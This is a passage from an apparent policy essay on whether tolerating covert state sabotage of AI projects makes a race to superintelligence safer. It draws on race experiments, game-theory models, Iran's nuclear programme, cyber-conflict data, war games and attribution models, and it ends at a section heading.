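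Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff.

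The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of the experiment's currency. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of this grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

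Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, meaning they recorded them publicly in advance, but the results did not support them. People did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and a test of their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The results that bear on sabotage come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after seeing that their predictions had failed.

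The clearest of these results is that unsafe behaviour spread from one player to the other. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607). For a participant who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, this raises the chance to about 65 per cent.

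The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. So a participant who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would do so about 57 per cent of the time when one step behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. When participants had just chosen Unsafe and their rival had chosen Safe, being ahead made them slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

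The experiment therefore gives some support to the last column of the table, in which a developer that has fallen behind skips its checks. It gives stronger support to the idea that one careless developer makes its rival careless. If sabotage leads one developer to cut safety work and its rival notices, the rival may cut its own safety work too.

Several features of the experiment limit what governments can learn from it. Players could not sabotage each other, so they fell behind only because of choices the two of them had made. Someone who has lost ground to an attack may respond more angrily, or may stop to look for the intruder. Players also saw each other's choices after every round, which real developers often cannot do. A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas a loss of control of AI could harm both sides. The researchers did not randomly assign players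 to fall behind or to face an unsafe rival, so the associations do not establish cause and effect.

### When interference could make a race safer

The best argument for interference rests on the finding from contest experiments that sabotage discourages effort. Chowdhury and Gürtler observe that this can be beneficial when the effort is wasteful or harmful, as when employees bribe a manager for a promotion. Rushing to build superintelligence without adequate testing would also be harmful effort. If developers knew that rushing would bring sabotage, they might slow down, and careful developers would lose less by being careful.

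The racing and pacing model gives a rough idea of how large the threat would have to be. With limits of 0.5 and 1 and an effective hazard of 0.4, only racing is an equilibrium. If a company that races also faces sabotage that would permanently end its project, at a rate of 0.2, its total risk from racing rises to 0.6. That is enough to make pacing attractive if its rival paces too. But covert sabotage usually delays a project by a few months rather than ending it, so a threat limited to covert methods would have much less effect.

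As with MAIM, the threat works only if developers believe that safer projects will not be attacked. A company that expects sabotage whenever it is ahead has a reason to finish before the attack or to hide its lead. Because saboteurs tend to target the strongest competitor, it is natural for a leading company to expect sabotage unless governments say clearly that they will spare careful projects.

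Fear of sabotage might directly improve some safety work, because security is part of that work. A developer worried about intruders will restrict access to its models and check its training data more closely, and some of those checks would also catch accidental faults. But these measures take skilled people away from other tasks, so the developer could end up with a model that is hard to steal but poorly tested.

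Interference may also give researchers outside the leading companies more time, as it does in the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh. *Against racing to AGI* describes an objection from supporters of racing that alignment research depends on progress at the frontier. Researchers learn more about dangerous behaviour from capable systems than from weak ones, and capable systems can do some of the research. If that is right, a pause in capability progress also slows safety research, and four months of delay might reduce the danger by much less than 29 per cent.

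The objection applies less to a short delay than to a long one, because researchers rarely run out of things to learn about existing models in a few months. But studying those models takes computing power, which researchers often share with the teams training new ones, so shutting down a data centre would stop both kinds of work. A delay helps safety most when it holds up the next training run but lets researchers keep testing existing models.

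## What the threat of interference does to secrecy

Long before anyone attacks it, a developer that expects sabotage can move its computers to hardened or hidden sites, vet its staff more strictly, publish less, let fewer outsiders test its models and keep its most capable systems for internal use. These measures all make sabotage harder, but some also make it harder for outsiders to notice that a model is dangerous.

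### Security and secrecy

Security stops intruders from stealing or altering a model, while secrecy stops outsiders from learning about it. Some measures provide both, but they differ in what they take away from people who might catch a developer's mistakes:

| Measure | What it helps prevent | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access to the model's parameters | Theft, misuse and tampering | Little, if testers can still use the model under supervision |
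| Vetting staff | Bribery and blackmail | Little, unless staff become afraid to report problems |
| Hardening a data centre | Physical attack | Little, if they still know where it is and how large |
| Hiding a data centre | Physical attack and spying | A rough idea of the developer's computing power |
| Publishing less | Copying | The chance to find mistakes in the methods |
| Refusing outside tests | Leaks through the testers | Independent evidence of dangerous behaviour |
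| Keeping a capable system internal | Copying and unwanted attention | Experience with the system before it spreads |

Limits on access would be worth having even if no state ever sabotaged another, because they also stop criminals who want to misuse a model. Refusing outside tests mainly keeps others from learning about the developer. It also leaves the developer as the only judge of its own work when it may be behind schedule. A system kept internal could still do damage inside the company, for example by writing flawed code for its successor.

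The threat of sabotage gives a leading AI company a reason to hide its lead as well as to tighten its security. Outside testers then become a liability, because they know what its newest model can do.

Companies already keep secrets from their commercial rivals, so a norm that tolerated interference would add to existing secrecy. The early history of the atomic bomb shows that a race can produce secrecy without any sabotage. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how American physicists began to conceal their results around 1940, when a bomb started to look feasible. The United States did not know how far Germany had got, and pressed on. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

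Rivals may also misread protective measures. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state hardens its project and refuses to negotiate despite repeated warnings, others will have ample confirmation that its intentions are belligerent. But a developer might do the same only because it feared sabotage, and its rivals could then mistake its defenses for a bid for dominance.

### How Iran responded to sabotage

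Iran is the best-documented case of a state that restricted what outsiders could see of a technology while its enemies were sabotaging that technology. American sanctions were hurting Iran at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the sabotage contributed to the restrictions.

Interference has its clearest effect on hardening, the physical protection of sites. After the explosion at the Natanz centrifuge assembly plant in July 2020, Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains. A law passed that December required the country's atomic energy organisation to follow the standards of the Passive Defence Organisation, which protects sites against attack, when choosing where to install new centrifuges. Fear of air strikes was probably another reason for these measures, since Iran had already built one enrichment plant inside a mountain.

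The same law reduced inspections. On 27 November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, one of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later parliament gave the bill "double urgency" by 232 votes out of 246, according to Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Discuss Bill on Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions* (2020). Parliament passed it within the week, although President Hassan Rouhani objected that it would undermine diplomacy, according to CNN's *Iran's parliament passes bill threatening to boost uranium enrichment and suspend inspectors* (2020).

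The law required Iran to start enriching uranium to 20 per cent immediately, up from about 4.5 per cent, according to the translation in The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*. If other countries did not restore Iran's oil sales and banking links within two months, the government had to suspend all inspections beyond those in its basic safeguards agreement. These included inspections under the additional protocol, which gives International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors more tools and wider access. Officials who refused to carry out the law faced criminal penalties.

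The timing suggests that the killing mattered, and the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* says it "likely accelerated" the legislation. But the law's terms suggest that it was a response to sanctions, because lifting them would have preserved the inspectors' access. According to Tasnim's *Iran's Parliament Ratifies Outlines of Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions*, supporters presented the bill as a follow-up to Iran's earlier, phased reductions in its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal.

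In a note circulated as the IAEA's *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran named the 2018 American withdrawal from the deal and the renewed sanctions as the root causes, and cited the killing and the sabotage at Natanz as part of the background. Iran wanted sanctions relief, so it had a reason to stress sanctions. Domestic politics may also have played a part. Khalaji (2020), in *Iran's New Nuclear Law*, asks whether the law was a negotiating tactic, a domestic political tool or both.

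The killing most plausibly helped hardliners overrule a president who wanted talks. Sabotage alone had not had this effect. The Arms Control Association notes that in November 2020, four months after the explosion at Natanz, the IAEA had still seen no change in Iran's cooperation.

Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021. Sanctions remained in place, and on 23 February Iran stopped applying the additional protocol. Under a temporary arrangement, the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras kept recording, but Iran withheld the footage. The killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh contributed to this loss of access only indirectly, by speeding up a law that tied inspectors' access to sanctions relief.

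The next step followed sabotage much more closely. On 11 April an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Two days later Iran said it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, and by the end of the week it had started. Rouhani publicly called the decision an answer to the attack. The December law had already required the atomic energy organisation to meet any need for uranium enriched above 20 per cent, and talks on reviving the nuclear deal had just begun in Vienna, so Iran may also have wanted a stronger bargaining position. Even so, the sabotage probably determined the timing, and perhaps the level as well. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes nearly all the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons.

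In June 2025 Israel and then the United States openly bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran's parliament voted within days to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors left the country in early July. The agency could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had gone. The bombing was clearly the main cause of the suspension, though the agency's board had also angered Iran just before the war by finding it in breach of its obligations. Because these attacks were open and far more severe than covert interference, they are weak evidence of how a state would respond to it.

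Covert sabotage therefore seems to have quickly led Iran to harden its nuclear sites and enrich uranium to higher levels, but to limit inspections only in combination with a larger dispute. AI developers might cut off outsiders more readily, because most outside testers depend on a company's consent, whereas the inspectors in Iran worked under a treaty. Testers may also come under suspicion. Iranian officials have long accused the IAEA of passing information to Iran's enemies, and a company that had found a saboteur might similarly wonder whether its testers had helped.

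### Why watching looks like preparing to attack

A state that wants to know how close its rival is to superintelligence will probably have to spy on it. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains why this alarms the rival even if the spy only wants to watch. Spies find a weakness in a network, get inside, make sure they can return and then explore. Saboteurs take the same steps and then need only use their access to cause damage. A rival that finds an intruder before any damage occurs cannot tell whether it has found a spy or a saboteur.

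Getting into a well-protected network can take months, so a state that might want to sabotage a project in a crisis has to break in well beforehand, when it has no immediate plan to do harm. A state that only wants early warning of a dangerous project also has to break in early. Some intrusions are even defensive. Buchanan describes how the American NSA broke into the computers of Chinese hackers to find out whom they meant to attack next. If China had discovered the intrusion, it could not have been sure that the purpose was defensive.

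A developer can rationally treat every intruder as a saboteur even when most are only spying. Suppose that nine in ten intruders only spy, the tenth would ruin a training run, and a ruined run would cost 20 times as much as shutting the cluster down to search it. The expected loss from ignoring an intruder is then 0.1 × 20 = 2 times the cost of a shutdown, so the developer should shut down every time. Spying can therefore delay a project even when the spies don't intend to.

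A norm that tolerated spying but prohibited sabotage would be difficult to apply because the same access can serve both. Some cases are clear. Reading an engineer's email is spying because it damages nothing, while breaking into the cooling controls suggests sabotage because an intruder would learn little about the model there. But access to the training system may both reveal how capable the model is and allow someone to corrupt it. If Beijing found American code there, it would have to decide whether the code was acceptable spying before knowing its purpose.

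### The observability objection

MAIM depends on this kind of spying, because a state cannot sabotage a dangerous project in time unless it knows the project exists. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals will not see enough, so they may miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project by mistake. For example, Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and prepare to sabotage it, when China was only expanding its cloud computing services.

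Arnold worries mainly that chips and data centres are easier to observe than the ideas that make them productive. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with its R1 model, which it had developed for much less than American frontier models cost, partly through better algorithms. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for a rival to confirm it and respond. Any intelligence service would struggle to monitor dozens of laboratories, some working at several sites. Spying could also raise tensions, since an agency that learns how a rival's project works may use what it learns to catch up.

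A numerical example shows how secrecy could make mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose that 5 per cent of the projects an agency examines are real bids for dominance. It recognises 80 per cent of these, and wrongly raises the alarm about 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 per cent.

If developers became so secretive that the agency recognised only 60 per cent of real bids and raised the alarm about 20 per cent of harmless projects, it would miss twice as many real bids as before. The chance that an alarm was correct would fall to 14 per cent.

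Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also think rivals would have time to react, because most projections say an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They expect visibility to improve as the fear of sabotage makes governments more willing to accept inspections.

MAIM's defenders are right that abandoning it would not let governments see any better. But in their first reply, they treat visibility as independent of the norm. If tolerating sabotage leads developers to hide more, the norm makes visibility worse. Their second reply helps only if rivals notice when a recursion starts, which may be hard when it uses the same chips and buildings as ordinary research.

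The threat of sabotage could lead developers to accept inspections or to conceal their work. Showing a rival a harmless project makes sense if the rival will then leave it alone, but hiding it is safer if the rival might use the visit to choose targets. Silent toleration gives developers no assurance that a harmless project will be left alone, so it is more likely than declared limits to encourage concealment.

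### When information makes a race safer

Models of technology races disagree about whether competitors should know more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams trade safety for speed, compare three cases. In the first nobody knows any team's capability, in the second each team knows only its own, and in the third everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

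| Capability range | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A capability range of 3 means the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is three times what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The model is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that might already be ahead has less reason to take risks. But AI developers can hardly be that ignorant, because they test their own models.

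The last two columns are therefore the ones to compare. Public knowledge doubles the danger when the range is wide. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. Once capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts its precautions if it sees a rival close behind. When the range is narrow and enmity is low, public knowledge is safer because some leaders discover they are far enough ahead to be careful.

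These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. In their model, a team whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

1 / [1 + exp(−m × d)],

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. Suppose two teams are level and one gives up a tenth of full safety, so that d is 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52 per cent if m is 1, to 65 per cent if m is 6 and to 99 per cent if m is 50. Cutting safety is tempting only when it buys a good chance of victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is high, and in their main illustration the switch comes at 6.

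Accurate information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up, and the Cold War offers an example of each effect. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. In the space race, by contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was a close rival, and the United States sped up its own efforts. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since politics and prestige also influenced both races.

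It is unclear which case AI resembles. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and developers have made much of their progress by training larger versions of familiar models. This and the small American lead suggest that revealing capabilities could be dangerous. DeepSeek's unexpected success suggests that good ideas can still change which developers are ahead, which would make m lower.

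Both of these models let competitors choose their safety only once, so nobody can respond after seeing a rival slow down. In the pacing model by Fudenberg and Koh, companies keep adjusting their speed, and information helps them to cooperate. Suppose that rivals see a company's capabilities only when it deploys a model, after a lag of L. A company that secretly abandons pacing can race for that long before anyone reacts, and gains a lead of

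L × (1 − g),

where g is the speed at which safety advances. If g is 0.5 and the lag is six months, the secret lead is worth three months of full-speed development.

At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. With the values used earlier for this model (α of 2, β of 1 and g of 0.5), a discount rate of 3 a year and a constant hazard of 0.8 a year above the safety threshold, the longest tolerable lag is about four months. The limit is about one month at a hazard of 0.6 and seven months at 0.9, because companies that fear disaster more have less reason to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the lag. A developer that shut them out for fear of sabotage would lengthen the lag, and might make pacing impossible even if nobody attacked.

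When stopping is permanent, the speed of detection can determine whether rivals stop at all. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each race until they decide to stop for good. A company that stops first falls behind until its rival notices and stops too. If detection is too slow, racing forever, which makes disaster certain, becomes an equilibrium. In one example, this happens when the rival takes more than 15 units of time on average to notice. If detection is fast enough, the companies always stop eventually, and on average they go only a little further than they would with perfect information.

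When the companies have very little trust in each other, however, a partial improvement in monitoring could be worse than none. If each gives its rival only about an 8 per cent chance of being willing ever to stop, and the average detection lag is 3, both can still agree to stop at the same moment, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would mean a long period of shared danger. With a lag of 1, that period is short enough that each prefers to let the other go first, so neither stops. Cutting the lag to 0.5 makes stopping possible again, since a company that goes first can expect a quick response.

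Developers also need to share evidence of danger, but competition can discourage them from doing so. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning lets others repair the weaknesses the system could exploit, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, which may prompt a rival to speed up. In the model, advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

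Suppose a laboratory gains 10 from giving a warning, loses 3 in preparing it and has a 50 per cent chance of making its rival speed up. A leader that would lose 12 if the rival sped up gains 10 − 3 − 6 = 1 on average by giving the warning, while a weaker laboratory that would lose 4 gains 5. Ding does not consider sabotage, but if revealing its progress also exposed the leader to an expected loss of 2 from sabotage, the leader would keep quiet. The threat of sabotage could therefore reduce warnings from the laboratories most likely to find new dangers. Rivals might offset some or all of this effect, because a rival that knows leaders are keeping quiet will infer less progress from each warning and speed up less often.

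Ding finds that a confidential channel for reporting dangers, used alongside public warnings, can make each public warning much less likely to provoke a rival. Under a norm that tolerated sabotage, whoever received the reports would need very good security, since a saboteur could learn from them which laboratory to attack.

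## Whether retaliation stays limited

If an American developer discovered that Chinese intelligence had corrupted its last training run, Washington could choose not to retaliate, sabotage a Chinese developer in a similar way, or do something more harmful. If it did something more harmful and Beijing responded with something worse, the two would be in a retaliation spiral, in which each side answers the other's last act with a more harmful one. If such spirals were common, tolerating interference would be very dangerous, because a small act of sabotage could lead to war. They have been rare in two decades of cyber conflict, but some of the reasons for this may not apply to AI.

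### Two decades of cyber incidents

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, with several colleagues, collect data on publicly known cyber operations between rival states. Version 2.0 of their dataset contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. Spying accounts for 61 per cent of them and simple disruption for 28 per cent. Only 10.7 per cent, or about 46 incidents, did more serious damage to the target's systems. No incident scores above six on the researchers' severity scale, which runs from one, for probing a network, to ten, for an attack that directly causes mass death.

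Valeriano and Jensen had already examined the incidents up to 2016 in a paper for the Cato Institute, and concluded that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them." If that is right, tolerating interference is less likely to lead to escalation than it might seem. But sabotage is also a poor deterrent, which weakens the case for MAIM because it relies on the threat of sabotage.

Even angry victims have usually responded mildly. In 2022 Iran launched destructive cyber operations against Albania, which was hosting an Iranian opposition group's conference. Albania considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause, but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

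The dataset includes only operations that somebody made public, so a government that retaliated in secret would look like one that did nothing. The published summary also does not report how often victims retaliated.

There are also too few serious incidents to rule out a small risk of war from each one. Suppose each act of serious damage had an independent 1 per cent chance of starting a war. There would be about a 63 per cent chance that 46 such acts started none (0.99 to the power 46), so a peaceful record would be likely. But if a tolerant norm led to 100 such acts, the chance of at least one war would also be about 63 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence that a single act of sabotage is unlikely to cause a war, but much weaker evidence that war would remain unlikely if a norm made sabotage routine.

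### Surveys and experiments

People seem to react less strongly to cyberattacks than to physical attacks with the same effects. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this on almost 1,100 Americans recruited online. Their nine scenarios described a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on an American power plant that caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout (Schneider 2018, *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*). When the attack killed thousands, 42 per cent of respondents supported air strikes in response to a cyberattack, compared with 55 per cent for a conventional attack and 62 per cent for a nuclear one (Kreps and Schneider, Good Authority).

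The reason for the gap is unclear. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) points out that cyber and conventional terrorism provoke similar psychological responses. The gap is also modest, since two in five respondents still wanted air strikes after a cyberattack.

Sabotage of a training run would probably kill nobody, so public responses to economic damage are more relevant than responses to deaths. According to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that Americans thought billions of dollars of damage warranted the same retaliation as several deaths. The attack itself mattered more than whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military. Destroying a very expensive training run might therefore anger the public about as much as an attack that killed several people.

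The most detailed recent experiment suggests that deniable attacks provoke escalation more often, but on a smaller scale. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia that left four American soldiers and eight civilians dead or wounded. Half the versions described a cyberattack and half an armed attack. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor.

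The researchers counted a response as escalation if it moved from covert to open methods, for example by answering a cyberattack with a physical one, or if it hit a sponsor instead of the group that attacked. By this measure, 40.7 per cent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5 per cent after an armed attack. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, which gave cadets more ways to escalate after a cyberattack. A fairer comparison is with the rate expected if cadets had chosen at random. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 54 per cent of cadets escalated, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 per cent escalated, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance.

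Most cadets still preferred a limited response, and many said they wanted to deter further attacks without starting a larger conflict. When the Iranian army was the attacker, 27 per cent favoured a physical attack on Iran, compared with only 7 per cent when the attacker was a group with known ties to Iran. But a third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to escalate to physical force. The cadets are also future junior officers, who are more hawkish than civilians and would not make decisions about a rival's data centres.

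### What players do in war games

Experienced officials have been more restrained than the cadets. In *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, Schneider reviewed six games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. The American teams suffered large cyberattacks, some of which had effects in allied countries comparable to those of nuclear weapons. No American team responded to these attacks, even though the organisers told the players who was responsible, which should have made retaliation more likely.

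In five of the six games, players also refused to use cyber weapons until conventional weapons had done damage, and were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch cyberattacks. In the sixth, a risk-taking team leader opened with cyberattacks and then launched a large conventional offensive. One leader's temperament was enough to break the pattern, which is worrying if a tolerant norm depends on many leaders holding back over many years.

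Jensen and Valeriano found similar restraint among ordinary people. When they gave 800 online respondents a crisis to manage, 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted a stronger offensive response (*Frankly, the United States is under attack*, The Monkey Cage, 2018). Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer later ran a game with 580 players and found that a cyber vulnerability in nuclear forces did not give players an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023).

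Recent games are less reassuring. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes three games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, designed to test whether deaths from a large cyberattack on the United States would push policymakers towards force. The United States has treated most cyberattacks as crimes or natural disasters. Harding and colleagues found that policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. Past restraint may therefore have been a habit formed in minor cases, and policymakers may have no agreed policy for a serious one.

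### Why leaders have held back

The simplest explanation is that most cyberattacks do little harm. A government has little to avenge if its engineers can restore the damaged systems in a week. This explanation fits sabotage that delays an AI project by a few days, but it would not apply if a government believed sabotage had made it lose the race.

Uncertainty about the culprit also gives leaders who don't want a confrontation an excuse to wait, since they can truthfully say that the investigation is continuing. In a survey experiment with 2,025 people, support for retaliating against hypothetical cyberattacks fell as intelligence agencies became less sure of the culprit, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024).

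Leaders can also use a cyberattack as a milder substitute for force. In June 2019, after Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes at the last minute but allowed an operation to disrupt Iranian computers. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Iran's supreme leader blocked any large, direct retaliation. But an analysis for the Atlantic Council disputes the assumption that reversible cyber operations give leaders a safe way out of a crisis in which time is short and war is already likely. Healey and Jervis (2020) think that cyber operations release pressure in calm periods, but that their effect depends on the situation and can change quickly.

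Rivals sometimes hide each other's covert acts. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones during the Korean War. They flew aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings and avoided areas where the Americans could capture them. American intelligence knew about them, partly from hearing Russian on the radio, but American leaders kept quiet because they feared that the public would demand a wider war if it learned that Soviet forces were killing Americans. Soviet leaders also wanted to avoid a wider war, so both governments kept the pilots' role secret.

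Carson calls this collusion, and silent toleration of AI sabotage would depend on something similar. If the US government discovered that China had corrupted a training run, it might complain only in private, which would avoid the public anger that makes restraint difficult. The arrangement worked in Korea because governments controlled nearly all the evidence. At an AI company, hundreds of engineers might know about a failed run, and some of them would talk. A rule the US securities regulator adopted in 2023 also requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it important to investors, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

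### Retaliation against banks, and malware that spread

Iran's response to Western pressure in 2012 and 2013 hit targets that had little to do with the original dispute, though it did not lead to continually escalating retaliation. In August 2012, malware called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Over the following months, hackers working for Iran flooded the websites of major American banks with traffic, at times locking out hundreds of thousands of customers.

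An NSA document from April 2013, later published by *The Intercept*, describes the attacks on banks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. It also notes that Iran's oil industry had suffered a similar attack a few months before Shamoon. Iran learned in 2010 that Stuxnet had sabotaged its centrifuges, about two years before it retaliated. Western governments also tightened sanctions on Iranian oil and banking in 2012, and Iran's choice of an oil company and banks as targets suggests that it was responding to the sanctions too.

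Retaliation stayed limited in the sense that the United States brought criminal charges against seven Iranians in 2016 and did not respond with open force. But Iran could not easily sabotage an American nuclear programme, so it attacked companies it could reach, one of them in a third country. A state that is behind in AI may have the same problem. If the leader's training clusters were too well protected, the state might attack hospitals or banks, and a norm about AI projects would do little to protect them.

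NotPetya is a better example of harm that the attacker could not contain. In June 2017 Russian military hackers put malware into an update for Ukrainian tax software. It spread through company networks around the world, and the White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk, which Russia had no quarrel with, had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers.

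The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. The United States responded with sanctions and, in 2020, criminal charges. When the drug company Merck claimed for its losses, its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war, but American courts sided with Merck. A cyberattack can therefore cause billions of dollars of damage in many countries without crossing the threshold of war. NotPetya may have stayed below that threshold partly by luck, since it also disrupted hospitals and governments might have reacted differently if many patients had died.

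Malware aimed at one Chinese laboratory might also disable a French one or a hospital that used the same software. The attacker could not rely on every affected government not to retaliate.

### When several states could be responsible

Victims often do not know whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender facing several possible attackers, at most one of which gets a chance to attack. The defender then sees evidence that may be wrong, so it might miss a real attack, detect one that never happened, or blame the wrong attacker.

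Let y be what the defender gains by retaliating against the right attacker. Retaliating against the wrong one costs 1 − y. If b is the chance that a suspect is guilty, retaliating is worthwhile when

b × y > (1 − b) × (1 − y), which simplifies to b > 1 − y.

A defender for whom y is 0.25 therefore retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. Each attacker attacks if it expects to gain more than the attack adds to its risk of punishment.

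One state's aggression can encourage others by drawing suspicion away from them. If China sabotaged American training runs more often, Washington would be more inclined to blame China for a suspicious failure and less inclined to blame Russia. Russia would then run less risk by attacking, so it would attack more. A norm of tolerating sabotage that Washington and Beijing designed for each other could lead other states to join in.

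States have disguised their cyberattacks as the work of other states. Baliga and colleagues cite a Russian attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, which the hackers routed through North Korean internet addresses. They also describe how in 1998 the Pentagon blamed Iraq for break-ins at its networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from, although the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

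Better detection can make matters worse. In one of the model's examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the evidence from the rest points to Israel. It misses a third of Saudi attacks, mistakes a third for Israeli ones and correctly identifies a third. Israel attacks on 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia on half. When the evidence points to Israel, Iran is 76 per cent sure that Israel attacked, so it retaliates.

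Now suppose Iran begins to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but mistakes them for Saudi ones. When evidence points to Saudi Arabia, the chance that it is guilty is now only 38 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating against it. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so when evidence points to Israel, the chance that it is guilty is now only 62 per cent, and Iran stops retaliating against Israel too. Both countries then attack whenever they can, and Iran deters no attacks even though it detects more of them than before.

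Even conclusive evidence can weaken deterrence if it appears only some of the time. In another example, North Korea is the only possible attacker, and the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. When an attack seems to come from North Korea but investigators can't find the code, the United States is less sure that North Korea attacked than it would have been before it knew about the code. It therefore retaliates less often in those cases, and the chance of a North Korean attack rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

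In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as does detecting more attacks when the new evidence identifies the culprit correctly. AI developers would therefore benefit from better tools for recognising ordinary hardware faults. Sensors that revealed more intrusions but could not distinguish Chinese hackers from Russian ones might weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues also find that a government able to commit in advance should sometimes promise to retaliate less after ambiguous attacks.

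The model is more useful for understanding deterrence than spirals of retaliation, because it ends once the defender has retaliated. Since nobody in the model can strike back, a more aggressive defender always deters attacks better. In a real confrontation, Washington might punish an innocent state, which would see the punishment as an unprovoked attack.

### The same warning sign under two norms

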